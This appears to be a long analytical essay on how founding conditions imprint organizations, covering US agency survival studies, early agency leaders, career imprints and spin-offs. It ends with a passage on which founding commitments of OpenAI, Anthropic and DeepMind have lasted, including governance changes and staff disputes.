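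McCubbins and colleagues had part of an answer, because they treat procedures as limits that Congress and the president accept on their own later interference. But Lewis notes that a newly elected majority can repeal those limits. He argues that agencies outside the president's control stay close to what the middle member of Congress wants. That member's views change more slowly than those of successive presidents, so later Congresses have less reason to abolish such agencies. Lewis had to assume this link, since no measure of policy covers all agencies.

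Direct evidence on procedures is mixed. Neal Woods surveyed state government administrators about three procedural requirements, including one to weigh a rule's costs against its benefits. Where such requirements applied, administrators reported that elected officials had less influence on the content of rules, which contradicts the idea that procedures tighten politicians' control. The finding contradicts the deck-stacking theory less clearly, because politicians have less need to intervene if the procedures already favor the groups they want to help, and because the survey recorded administrators' impressions, not which groups got the rules they wanted.

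### Do agencies live forever?

An agency's design can have lasting effects only if the agency survives. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of the 175 agencies in the cabinet departments of 1923 still existed in 1973, which suggests that most agencies last. In contrast, *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that most agencies created since 1946 had ended by the end of 1997. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) followed the agencies of the New Deal, the many new programs of President Franklin Roosevelt's first term.

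| Study | Agencies | Ended | Ended per year | What counted as an end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 that existed in 1923, followed to 1973 | 27 (15%) | 0.3% | The boundary around the group disappeared |
| Lewis | 426 created from 1946 to 1997 | 251 (59%) | 3.8% | Abolition, or a new name, location and function together |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created from 1933 to 1936, followed to 2007 | 47 (75%) | 2.5% | Abolition, merger or division |

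Lewis gives the figure as 62 percent in his text, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in his later article. Yearly rates are the fairest comparison because the studies cover different lengths of time. The agencies in Lewis's study ended at more than ten times the yearly rate of those in Kaufman's.

Much of the gap comes from the choice of agencies. Kaufman started with agencies that existed in 1923, so he missed any that Congress created in 1930 and abolished in 1950. The same survivorship bias affects studies of old companies. It matters more because the risk of abolition peaks about five years after an agency's creation, as Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, and many of the agencies of 1923 were already far older than that. Kaufman also left out independent agencies, and many of the agencies he did include carried out basic functions that every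 government needs.

Some of the remaining difference comes from how the studies define the end of an agency. In 1949 the National Archives moved into a larger agency and got a slightly different name and some new duties. Lewis counts this as a new agency, while Boin and colleagues count it as the same one because it kept its head, staff and building. Lewis also counts the merger of four narcotics agencies into the Drug Enforcement Administration as four endings, although it gave people who wanted tougher enforcement a stronger agency.

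The New Deal figures suggest that the termination rate depends more on which agencies are studied than on how termination is defined. Boin and colleagues defined termination more strictly than Lewis, yet their yearly rate is much closer to his than to Kaufman's. But some of their agencies were emergency programs that nobody expected to last, which pushes the rate up.

Lewis reports that when a government agency is closed, another body usually takes over its work. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created a board in the Transportation Department to do the remaining work. If the staff move too, they may take their old habits with them, so the influence of an agency's founding can continue after what Lewis counts as the agency's death.

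### Which founding features help an agency survive?

In his 2004 article, Lewis tested five features that weaken a president's control over an agency. Congress can create the agency by statute instead of leaving the president to do it by order. It can exempt the agency from presidential reorganization plans or from the usual review by the White House budget office. It can also give the agency's heads fixed terms and limit how many of them may belong to one party.

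Several features of an agency's design were associated with longer lives. In Lewis's model, an agency exempt from normal budget review has about a 60 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20 percent for others. The chance is 35 percent for agencies whose heads have fixed terms and 25 percent for the rest. A rule on party balance more than doubles an agency's chance of lasting that long. Having a board or commission in charge did not help by itself, and with other features held constant, agencies under a single administrator were about three times as likely to last fifty years.

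The budget result is weaker evidence about founding than it looks, because Lewis knew which agencies had the exemption but not when they got it, and some got it after their creation. Agencies that last longer have more chances to win an exemption, so long life may partly explain the exemption. The estimate for exemption from reorganization plans is also shaky, because only one agency with that exemption ended. Congress may also protect agencies that already have powerful supporters. Lewis accounted for what each agency did and whether one party controlled the government when it began, but he had no direct measure of its outside support.

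Among the New Deal agencies, having a board raised the risk of ending for about the first six and a half years and lowered it afterwards. Being outside any larger agency had the same pattern, but the change came at about five and a half years. The published coefficients imply that a board multiplied the risk almost ninefold in an agency's second year and cut it by nearly 90 percent in its twentieth. The sizes of these effects are not credible because the data include only 47 endings, though the change of direction may be real. It could also come from selection, if the weakest agencies with boards ended early and the stronger ones survived.

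Boin and colleagues' results on distance from the president are harder to use, because two versions of the measure give opposite results. Creation by statute had no clear effect once they allowed for other features, and neither did a sunset clause, which sets a date for an agency to close. They suggest that a closing date may discourage critics from attacking an agency and motivate its staff to prove its worth.

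Politics after the founding also affects how long an agency lasts. In Lewis's 2002 study, an agency's yearly risk of ending was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created. But 83 percent of the New Deal agencies that ended did so while Democrats, the party that had created them, held both the presidency and Congress. The relief agencies in particular lost their purpose when the mass unemployment of the 1930s ended.

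Good management may do little to protect an agency from closure. In a study of British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, James, Petrovsky and colleagues found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that drew a lot of media attention. Meeting performance targets did not make an agency less likely to be closed, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced.

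### What first leaders built

An agency can keep its original statute while the daily work of its staff changes completely. Three American agencies with famous early leaders help to show the difference between a lasting statute and lasting practices.

In 1897 Congress defined the purposes of the national forests as protecting the forest, securing the flow of water and supplying timber. In 1905 it moved the forests from the Interior Department to the Agriculture Department, where Gifford Pinchot ran a small forestry bureau that became the Forest Service. Daniel Carpenter, in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), argues that Pinchot had earned this transfer through years of building alliances and a reputation for expertise, which would mean that he shaped the law as well as the agency.

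Pinchot probably had his most lasting influence through recruitment. His family paid for a forestry school at Yale, which opened in 1900 and trained many of the Forest Service's early officers. He also gave rangers a pocket-sized book of rules and left many decisions to local offices. President William Howard Taft dismissed him in 1910, only five years after his agency took over the federal forest reserves.

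Half a century later, Kaufman studied five of the service's districts for *The Forest Ranger* (1960). He found that rangers mostly did what headquarters wanted, although he had expected each district to act independently because they worked far from headquarters, among ranchers and loggers who wanted favors. The rangers followed a thick manual, and inspectors checked their work against the diaries they kept each day. The service moved them often, which kept them from forming close ties with local interests. It also recruited mainly from forestry schools, whose graduates already shared its view of what a forest was for. The manual and inspections show that the service did not rely on founding values alone, but few of the men Kaufman met could have worked under Pinchot.

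The U.S. Forest Service recruited mainly foresters for about seventy years, until Congress passed environmental laws in the 1970s that required it to study how its plans would affect wildlife and water. The agency hired biologists and other specialists to do this work, and foresters lost their dominance. Environmental groups used the same laws to sue the agency, and its timber harvest fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1980s and the early 2000s.

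The Federal Bureau of Investigation had almost no founding law. The attorney general set it up by order in 1908, after Congress had stopped his department from borrowing Secret Service agents. J. Edgar Hoover was not its first leader, but he took over in 1924 after a series of scandals, when the attorney general wanted a fresh start, and that gave him something like a founder's freedom. He dismissed political appointees, preferred recruits with training in law or accounting, centralized the bureau's files and promoted agents from within. He led the bureau until he died in 1972.

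Hoover led the bureau for 48 years, and during that time nobody could tell which of its habits had become part of the organization and which lasted only because he insisted on them. Some of his practices ended soon after he was gone. Congressional investigators exposed the bureau's secret campaigns against political groups in the mid-1970s, and a 1976 law limited future directors to ten years. But the official commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, found that the bureau still judged its work largely by arrests and prosecutions, which had hampered its efforts to prevent terrorism. This habit may be an imprint from Hoover's time, or it may come from the bureau's place inside a department of prosecutors, which would give any investigative bureau a reason to count convictions.

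In 1933 Congress passed a detailed law creating the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation with a three-member board. Its job was to build dams, control floods, generate electricity and develop fertilizer across a poor region of the South. The law barred political tests for staff but did not specify how the authority should work with farmers.

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes how the first board of the Tennessee Valley Authority shaped the agency. Board member Harcourt Morgan, a former president of the University of Tennessee, ran the farm program through the region's agricultural colleges and their network of local advisers. Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organization brings outside groups into its decisions to win their support, and they gain influence over what it does. The colleges mostly served better-off white farmers, so the program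 did little for tenants and Black farmers. The authority also gave up a plan to keep broad strips of land around its reservoirs for public use, and its farm staff opposed other federal agencies that were trying to help the rural poor.

Selznick thought that the farm alliance also protected the authority's electricity program from local hostility. If so, the first board gave up part of the mission to save the rest. Electricity later outgrew the authority's other work, first because of wartime demand and then because a 1959 law let the authority borrow money to build power plants. The farm alliance, which had seemed important in the 1930s, mattered less as fertilizer became a minor part of the work. The authority is still a federal corporation, but a 2004 law gave it a part-time board of nine.

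All three agencies are famous because they became powerful, so their first leaders were probably more influential than most. Evidence from more ordinary beginnings is scarce. The first managers of the Social Security Board, created in 1935, had to hire thousands of people quickly. They chose staff by civil service examination and taught them the principles of social insurance as well as the rules. Martha Derthick's *Agency Under Stress* (1990) describes how the agency long prided itself on prompt, courteous service. It struggled in 1974, when it took over an aid program for the poor that required staff to check people's incomes and living arrangements. The early training may have suited the new work badly, but Derthick puts much of the blame on politicians, who gave the agency a hard job and too little time to prepare.

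### Law, leader or recruitment?

Hiring rules also reflect the period in which an agency began. In 1977 Marshall Meyer and Craig Brown published a study of more than 200 city, county and state finance agencies surveyed in 1966 and again in 1972. An agency's era of origin helped predict how formal its personnel procedures were. Civil service reform separated the earlier eras from the later ones. Agencies with more formal procedures also tended to have more levels of management, so the founding period could indirectly affect the rest of their structure.

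But Meyer and Brown also found that civil service laws and federal requirements kept pushing agencies toward formal rules, whatever their origins. Six years of data can't fully separate the effect of an agency's founding era from that of its age. Their study supports the idea that founding conditions affect recruitment, though later laws can gradually obscure that effect.

Law seems to last longest of the three influences, mainly through the form it gives an agency. The Forest Service has been in the Agriculture Department since 1905, and the Tennessee Valley Authority has been a federal corporation since 1933. Recruitment comes next. Foresters dominated the Forest Service for decades after everyone who had worked for Pinchot retired. A first leader's influence is usually the shortest, unless the leader builds it into hiring or, like Hoover, stays for half a century.

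But recruitment can affect an agency's daily work more than law does. The purposes Congress wrote into law in 1897 were broad enough to permit heavy logging in the 1980s and very little by 2002. Between Pinchot's time and the environmental laws, a ranger's forestry training was a better guide than the statute to how he would manage a forest.

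## Do people carry the norms of their first workplace with them?

Forest rangers learned what a forest was for at forestry school, before they joined the Forest Service. A first employer can similarly shape people before they move to other organizations. Monica Higgins of Harvard studied this in *Career Imprints* (2005). She used the term "career imprint" for the capabilities, connections, confidence and ways of thinking that people share because they worked for the same employer at the same time.

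Her main example was Baxter, a healthcare company in Illinois, which she compared with its neighbor Abbott. In the 1970s Baxter hired young business school graduates and soon sent many of them abroad to run whole subsidiaries with little supervision. Abbott's young managers usually had narrower jobs in specialized departments. When the biotechnology industry began growing quickly around 1980, its investors needed people who could run a company that did not yet have a product. Henri Termeer, who had run Baxter's German business, later led Genzyme, and Gabriel Schmergel, who had run its international operations, led Genetics Institute. Baxter supplied far more of the new industry's leaders than Abbott did.

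Comparing two companies can show how an imprint might form, and it rules out a few explanations because both companies were in the same state and broad business. But it cannot show that early responsibility made the difference. Baxter may have attracted more adventurous graduates, or its managers may have had more reason to leave. Investors who did well with one Baxter manager may also have looked for another, which would be path dependence. And Higgins chose Baxter because its former managers had become so prominent, so the comparison reveals little about how often a company has this effect.

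### What mentors pass on

People who share a mentor's attitudes may have chosen the mentor for that reason. *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching* (Liu, Stuart and Azoulay, 2017) avoids much of this problem by studying several hundred biomedical scientists who had won early-career grants from the Pew and Searle programs. Such scientists usually spend a few years in a senior scientist's laboratory after their doctorate. In oral histories, they said they had picked a laboratory for its research subject, reputation or location. They hardly ever mentioned whether its head took out patents, a practice many academic biologists still regarded with suspicion.

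But the heads of these laboratories differed in their attitude to patenting, and the young scientists tended to adopt the attitude of the head they had worked for. Those whose mentors had patented were more likely to patent when they later ran their own laboratories.

This is evidence of influence because people choose one another for a few traits and get the others too. A young scientist who moves to Boston to study a particular protein may find a mentor who patents everything or one who patents nothing. If patenting played no part in the choice, the mentor's attitude toward it is close to random among young scientists with the same subject and preferred city.

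The researchers still had to account for subject, because some subjects lead to more patents than others. They did this partly by weighting, which works as in this invented example with 200 scientists.

| Research subject | Mentor | Scientists | Share who later patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercially promising | Patents | 80 | 40% |
| Commercially promising | Does not patent | 20 | 30% |
| Less promising | Patents | 20 | 20% |
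| Less promising | Does not patent | 80 | 10% |

A simple comparison gives 36 percent for scientists whose mentors patent and 14 percent for the rest, a gap of 22 points. Most of that gap comes from differences between subjects. Weighting each scientist by the inverse of the chance that someone in their subject would have their kind of mentor removes this part. The 80 scientists in the first row had an 80 percent chance, so each counts as 1.25 people. The 20 in the second row had a 20 percent chance, so each counts as 5. Every row then represents 100 people, and the two figures become 30 and 20 percent. The remaining gap of 10 points is the mentor's true effect in this example.

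Weighting adjusts only for traits the researchers know about. A young scientist who privately hoped to start a company might have favored a commercially minded mentor and never mentioned it in an interview. To guard against such motives, Liu and colleagues also used an instrumental variable, and the result held. Most of the effect is probably real, although a mentor could also raise a former student's patenting by introducing the student to companies, without changing the student's attitude.

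To separate influence from choice, Eesley and Wang (2017), in *Social influence over career choice*, randomly assigned students in an entrepreneurship class to mentors who either were or were not entrepreneurs. Students with entrepreneur mentors were more likely to join a young company after their studies, but no more likely to found one. The effect was stronger for students with two such mentors than for those with one. It appeared mainly among students whose parents were not entrepreneurs, presumably because the others had already learned about entrepreneurship at home. All the students had chosen to take the class, so the mentors may have encouraged an existing interest more than they created a new one.

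Mentors may also affect how people run an organization decades later. *Not All Bridging Ties Are Equal* (McEvily, Jaffee and Tortoriello, 2012) examined "bridging ties", which connect people in otherwise separate circles, in the legal profession in Nashville, Tennessee, from 1933 to 1978. Such ties usually break quickly, and earlier research had found only short-lived benefits. In Nashville, however, ties that lawyers formed early in their careers were still associated with the growth of their firms many years later. András Tilcsik, who also studies career imprints, explains in an interview, *How does your early career imprint shape your future success?*, that young lawyers learned from experienced ones how to practice law and manage a firm, and used this knowledge once they became partners.

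A contact who only sent clients would stop being useful when the relationship ended, so the delay fits learning better than it fits referrals. But able or well-connected young lawyers probably found it easier to meet the best mentors, and they might have built large firms even without their help.

### Joining in good times or bad

An employer's fortunes when people join can also leave an imprint on them. Tilcsik (2014), in *Imprint-environment Fit and Performance*, followed professionals at two information technology services firms and recorded how well each firm was doing when they joined. They later performed best when the firm's situation resembled the one at the time they joined.

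This seems to be because people learn different ways of working with clients. According to the University of Toronto's *Best job performance comes from match between first and later work experiences* (2015), people who joined in good times may not know how to extend a project when work is scarce, while those who joined in lean times may struggle to keep up when business is good.

Tilcsik suggests that this can produce a "curse of extremes", in which people who join a firm at the best or worst of times do worse on average over their later years there. Suppose that a firm's fortunes over seven years, on a scale from 1 to 5, are 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5. Someone who joined at 3 is on average 0.9 points away from the conditions they started in, while someone who joined at 1 or 5 is on average 2 points away. If the firm had boomed throughout, the person who joined at 5 would have had the advantage.

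The quality of the recruits doesn't easily explain this pattern. A booming firm may lower its standards, but weaker recruits should do worse in every later year, not just in the lean ones. The firms could still have picked people who already suited conditions at the time, in which case the match would come from hiring rather than learning.

The strength of the effect depended on how far into their career someone was when they joined. It also depended on their colleagues, because newcomers picked up habits from people who had joined under other conditions. Tilcsik calls this secondhand imprinting. A consultant who joins in a boom but learns the job from someone who worked through the last slump may know how to handle both. Tilcsik suggests that managers could try something similar by giving people who arrive in a boom a slower project or two. In his dissertation, *Remembrance of Things Past*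 (2012), he proposed that a newcomer's first position in the network of working relationships also leaves an imprint that helps or hinders them depending on later conditions.

All of this happened inside the firms people had joined. In the interview, Tilcsik says his next question is whether they would take these imprints to other employers.

Most chief executives have worked for several companies, so their careers provide some evidence on whether people carry the norms of their first workplace with them. Schoar and Zuo (*Shaped by Booms and Busts*, 2011) found that managers who began work during a recession became chief executives sooner than others, but at smaller companies. Once in charge, they invested less in equipment and research, cut costs more and borrowed less.

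Executives don't choose when a recession happens, so comparing those who started work in one with those who didn't gives better evidence than comparing cautious and bold executives. People who started in a recession were more likely to begin at a small or private company, and the effects came largely from those first jobs. The recession itself may have taught them little, since a first employer with little money to spare might teach thrift in any year.

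The study covers only people who became CEOs, and those who started in recessions may have reached the job by a different route. If boards of struggling companies look for executives with a record of saving money, they will pick more people who started in recessions, and the company's situation will then explain some of the cost cutting. In *Recession CEOs Have an Edge* (2016), Schoar and Zuo report that share prices rose when companies announced the appointment of such executives, which they take as a sign that these executives are scarce. Investors evidently valued the executives' style, but the rise in share prices cannot show where that style came from.

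### When old habits get in the way

A large American insurer paid extra, as employers often do, to hire telephone claims staff with experience at competitors. Its managers concluded that these were their least successful recruits. The adjusters were used to haggling over settlements, but this company charged high prices and promised excellent service. When one adjuster heard that an appraiser was late, he gave the customer the appraiser's phone number. His manager thought the adjuster should have made the call himself.

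Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard (2008), in *Unpacking Prior Experience*, tested the managers' impression. They reconstructed the careers of 771 applicants, 197 of whom the company had hired, and used the rejected applicants to correct for the company's selection. For those hired, they had both a yearly assessment of 11 skills, which did not affect pay, and a separate performance review, which did.

People who had done the same kind of work before were somewhat more skilled, and greater skill went with better performance. But among equally skilled people, those with more experience performed worse. The published coefficients imply that one standard deviation more experience (on a logarithmic scale) went with a performance gain of about 0.10 points on a six-point scale through skill, and a loss of about 0.12 points through everything else. The two effects almost cancel, which helps explain why studies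 that look only at the total effect often find that experience makes little difference.

Dokko and colleagues attribute the loss to habits from earlier employers, but it could also result from comparing people of equal skill. If one adjuster needed ten years to reach a level of skill that a colleague reached in one, the colleague probably learns faster, and may do better on parts of the job that the skill rating misses. Experience would then look harmful even if nobody had brought bad habits.

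Some of the other results support the explanation that old habits caused the loss. Experience in unrelated work did no harm. The loss was smaller among employees whose supervisors considered them adaptable, and among those who felt they fitted the company's culture, although only 104 people answered the question about fit. If old habits were the cause, people who adjust easily or whose old norms matched the new ones should suffer least.

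The researchers had expected the loss to shrink as people spent longer at the insurer, but it did not. Earlier experience did matter less to skill the longer people stayed, since everyone eventually learned the work. Ideas about what it means to do the job well may be harder to replace than knowledge of how to do it.

People can carry norms into a new organization without changing it. The insurer's expectations didn't change, and the adjusters got lower ratings. *Set in Stone* likewise found that executives who moved between listed companies had little apparent effect on those companies' cultures. Career imprints probably matter most when the people who carry them become founders, because a new organization has no established culture to displace.

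### From parent firm to new firm

Law firms make this easy to study because lawyers often leave to start their own firms, and professional directories record where they worked before. In *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (2002), Damon Phillips traced these moves among Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996. He found that founders brought resources and routines from their old firms, which improved the new firms' chances of survival and reduced the old firms' chances.

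Founders also brought norms from their previous firms. In *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality* (2005), Phillips found that new firms promoted more women into leadership if their founders came from firms where women had held such positions, and fewer if their founders came from firms where women had mostly worked in junior posts.

Phillips could not assign lawyers to employers at random, and lawyers who favor promoting women may choose employers who already do so. A founder who takes along a few respected female colleagues will also have more women to promote, regardless of what the founder learned at the old firm. The old firm's character would still pass to the new one, but through recruitment, and the effect would end if those colleagues left.

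Research on spin-offs, companies started by people who left an employer in the same industry, has mostly examined technical knowledge. Rajshree Agarwal and colleagues studied makers of hard disk drives in *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (2004). Spin-offs from companies with strong technical and market knowledge started with more of that knowledge and tended to outlive other new entrants. Steven Klepper and Sally Sleeper found in *Entry by Spinoffs* (2005) that laser spin-offs usually started with lasers similar to those their founders' former employers made. In the family trees in *Imprinting through inheritance*, each generation of firms also resembled the one before it.

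Yet people often leave a company to start their own because they think their employer is making a mistake. In 2010, Klepper and Peter Thompson proposed a theory in which such disagreements lead to spin-offs. If they are right, founders should differ from the parent company on the point of disagreement and resemble it in most other respects, because they didn't object to its other practices and know no alternatives.

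The founders of Fairchild Semiconductor and Intel used what they had learned at their previous workplaces but changed what had worked badly there. In 1957 eight employees left William Shockley's laboratory in California because they found his management unbearable and disagreed with his decision to prioritize a new kind of diode over silicon transistors. They started Fairchild, gave its engineers much more freedom, and made silicon transistors using what they had learned from Shockley. In 1968 two of the eight, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, left to found Intel. Fairchild had struggled to get new products from its research laboratory into its factories, so Intel had no separate laboratory and developed its products on the production line. Fairchild's East Coast owner had also limited stock options to a small group, which led people to leave, so Intel gave options to many more of its staff.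 Otherwise Intel worked much as Fairchild had, with engineers in charge and a manufacturing process that built on Fairchild's.

A theory that allows for both copying and rebellion can explain any result after the fact. To test it, researchers would need to record what founders complained about before they left their old employers, predict that the new company will differ on those points, and check whether it differs less on others. Without such records, researchers can't rule out that a founder who explains the new company as a reaction to the old one is describing a disagreement that became important only later.

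Founders probably also copy more when the parent is successful, since they have less reason to doubt its methods. And they may exaggerate how much they differ from the parent to attract customers or recruits who dislike it. A new law firm that advertises humane working hours could still choose its partners exactly as the parent did.

### How far one organization's norms can spread

Even a norm that founders usually copy becomes rarer among a company's descendants with each generation. Suppose that every company has *m* spin-offs and that each spin-off keeps a given norm of its parent with probability *q*. If a spin-off that loses the norm never recovers it, then after *n* generations

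expected companies with the norm = (*m* × *q*)ⁿ

share of that generation with the norm = *q*ⁿ

If every company produces three spin-offs and each spin-off has an even chance of keeping its parent's norm, a single company with the norm has 243 descendants in the fifth generation, of which about eight, or 3 percent, have the norm. If the chance is 90 percent, 59 percent of them have it. An organization can therefore have many descendants that share its norms while most of its field does not, unless the founders of spin-offs keep the norms very consistently or companies outside the family copy them.

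People can carry some norms to a new workplace more easily than others. A scientist can decide alone to file a patent, and a chief executive can decide alone not to borrow. But a norm of maximum effort, like the one in Roberto Weber's coordination game, is of little use to someone whose new colleagues do not share it. To bring such a norm with them, several people probably have to move together, as the eight who left Shockley did.

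Whether people carry their old norms into a new workplace also depends on the state of the field. Biotechnology around 1980 had plenty of scientists but few experienced managers, so former Baxter employees could go straight to the top of companies that were still deciding how to work. Had they joined established drug makers, many would have had to give up their old habits, as the insurer's new adjusters did.

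## What has lasted from the founding of the leading AI labs?

Three of the leading AI companies began with promises about how their founders would handle success. DeepMind's founders started the company in London in 2010 and attached conditions when they sold it to Google in 2014. OpenAI opened in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit. A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic in January 2021 and later gave a trust the right to choose most of the company's directors. All three groups hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and feared what might happen if its owners cared only about profit.

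DeepMind is 16 years old, OpenAI almost 11 and Anthropic almost 6, so none is old enough to show an imprint lasting decades. A founder also still leads each one. But their histories show which early commitments survived very fast growth. The companies made some of the commitments in the table a few years after their founding, while they were still small.

| Lab | Commitment | Wording | Position in December 2026 | What kept or changed it |
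|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nonprofit form (2015) | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | A nonprofit foundation controls a for-profit company and owns 26% of it | Restructurings in 2019 and 2025 |
| OpenAI | Openness (2015) | Researchers "strongly encouraged to publish their work" | OpenAI publishes some research and some models, but not its strongest ones | Fear of misuse from 2019, then competition |
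| OpenAI | Purpose (2018 charter) | AGI that "benefits all of humanity" | Still the official mission | The 2025 restructuring gave the for-profit company the same mission |
| OpenAI | Help for a safer rival close to AGI (2018 charter) | To "stop competing with and start assisting" it | Unused | OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition |
| Anthropic | Public benefit purpose (2021) | "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" | Still a legal duty, now worded as the "long-term benefit of humanity" | Anthropic reworded it by 2023 and kept it when it listed |
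| Anthropic | Trust (2023) | "authority to elect and remove" some directors | The trust elects four of seven directors, with a check on one | New charters in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind (2023) | "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone | A 2026 policy revision that cited competitors |
| DeepMind | No military use (2014) | Unpublished | The US military uses Google's Gemini models, which Google DeepMind develops | Google dropped its own ban on weapons work in 2025 |
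| DeepMind | Ethics board (2014) | Unpublished | No public sign of activity | Google never named the members |

### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI at first publicly promised more openness than some of its founders planned to maintain. In January 2016, a month after the launch, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, told his cofounders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Elon Musk, who co-chaired the board with Sam Altman, replied "Yup". OpenAI's later secrecy is weaker evidence of a lost founding imprint than it seems, because some founders had never expected the openness to last.

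The nonprofit also changed the mission stated in its tax filings. In the filing for 2023, the mission was still to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of any need to make money for investors. The filing for 2024 dropped "safely" and the phrase about making money for investors.

OpenAI's founders had hoped to fund it through donations, but training large models cost far more than donors gave. In March 2019 they created a company that could accept investment but was controlled by the nonprofit. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI has always maintained that it could not have pursued its mission without this money. Critics reply that the money gave investors and staff a reason to resist the mission whenever it became expensive.

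The nonprofit board's power over the company faced its hardest test in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman as chief executive because he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about safety.

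OpenAI's directors still had the authority the nonprofit's founders had intended, and they used it to fire Sam Altman. But they could not run the company without its staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Most had joined after 2019 and had a financial stake in the for-profit company, which may explain why they signed, though loyalty to Altman could too.

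In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there. That October it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's safety committee can block a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

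OpenAI's founding as a charity had a lasting legal effect, because it allowed state officials to bargain over who would control the organization, which they could not have done with an ordinary start-up. The resulting settlement still falls well short of the nonprofit of 2015. The caps on investors' returns are gone, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals but thinks it is hard for such directors "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

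OpenAI has tried to address this concern. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. But under OpenAI's internal rules, Altman or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee steps in.

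The settlement may not be final either. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it, should the structure get in the way of a stock market listing.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded a rival, xAI, in 2023, and sued OpenAI in 2024. He accused Altman and another cofounder, Greg Brockman, of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a charity. OpenAI replied that Musk himself had supported a for-profit company in 2017 and had wanted to control it. In May 2026 the court dismissed the case because he had filed it too late, without ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

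### The October 2026 firings

Formal commitments are easier to trace than everyday norms, which usually become visible only when people disagree about them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety bodies. They wrote that they had followed "the working norms of the time" and that their dismissal suggested those norms were shifting.

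The letter responds to several allegations. All three deny leaking a story to the news site The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during an investigation of an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. He says he followed the policies OpenAI had at the time. Mikita Balesni had discussed limits on hard-to-monitor models with people at other companies and believed senior colleagues supported this. Jasmine Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and had asked to lose that access when she no longer needed it. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

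If the researchers are right, OpenAI abandoned a habit of open discussion that they trace to "its inception". But none of them worked there before 2019, when Wang was an intern, so they know its earliest culture only secondhand. They also acknowledge that OpenAI was writing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, so there may have been no settled norm to break. Both sides could be partly right if managers began to enforce rules that staff had long treated loosely. Growing companies often become more bureaucratic, as some start-ups in the Stanford project did.

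Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to back out of its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluation groups, including METR and Balesni's former employer, Apollo Research. The agreements address part of their concern, but they don't show whether OpenAI's own researchers still feel free to speak to outsiders.

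### Labs founded by people who left OpenAI

Anthropic's founders fit the theory that people who start spin-offs copy most of what their old employer did and change whatever they quarreled over. Several of them had helped show at OpenAI that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and Anthropic has followed the same approach ever since. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says they left because they wanted to give safety more weight and to work with people they trusted. They also chose a different legal form, a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent.

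Other people who left OpenAI also founded labs that differed from it. Sutskever voted to remove Altman in 2023 and left the following year to found Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and promised to publish research and code often. Musk set up xAI as a public benefit corporation, but it had dropped that status by 2024. Without records of what these founders planned to keep from OpenAI, the cases only illustrate the theory.

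Even the list of Anthropic's founders has changed. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, who left OpenAI with the others and has been at Anthropic since it began, is not among the seven people who control the founders' votes. The company had called him a cofounder in an announcement less than two weeks before it filed to go public, and a spokesperson said it was "still fair" to call him one. Researchers who study founders often depend on such labels, which a company can later revise for legal reasons.

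### Anthropic's trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is also younger than Anthropic itself. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of stock that it created after a funding round in 2023. Lawyers who had worked on the plan called it "a kind of modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) and explained that the trust would elect a growing number of directors over time.

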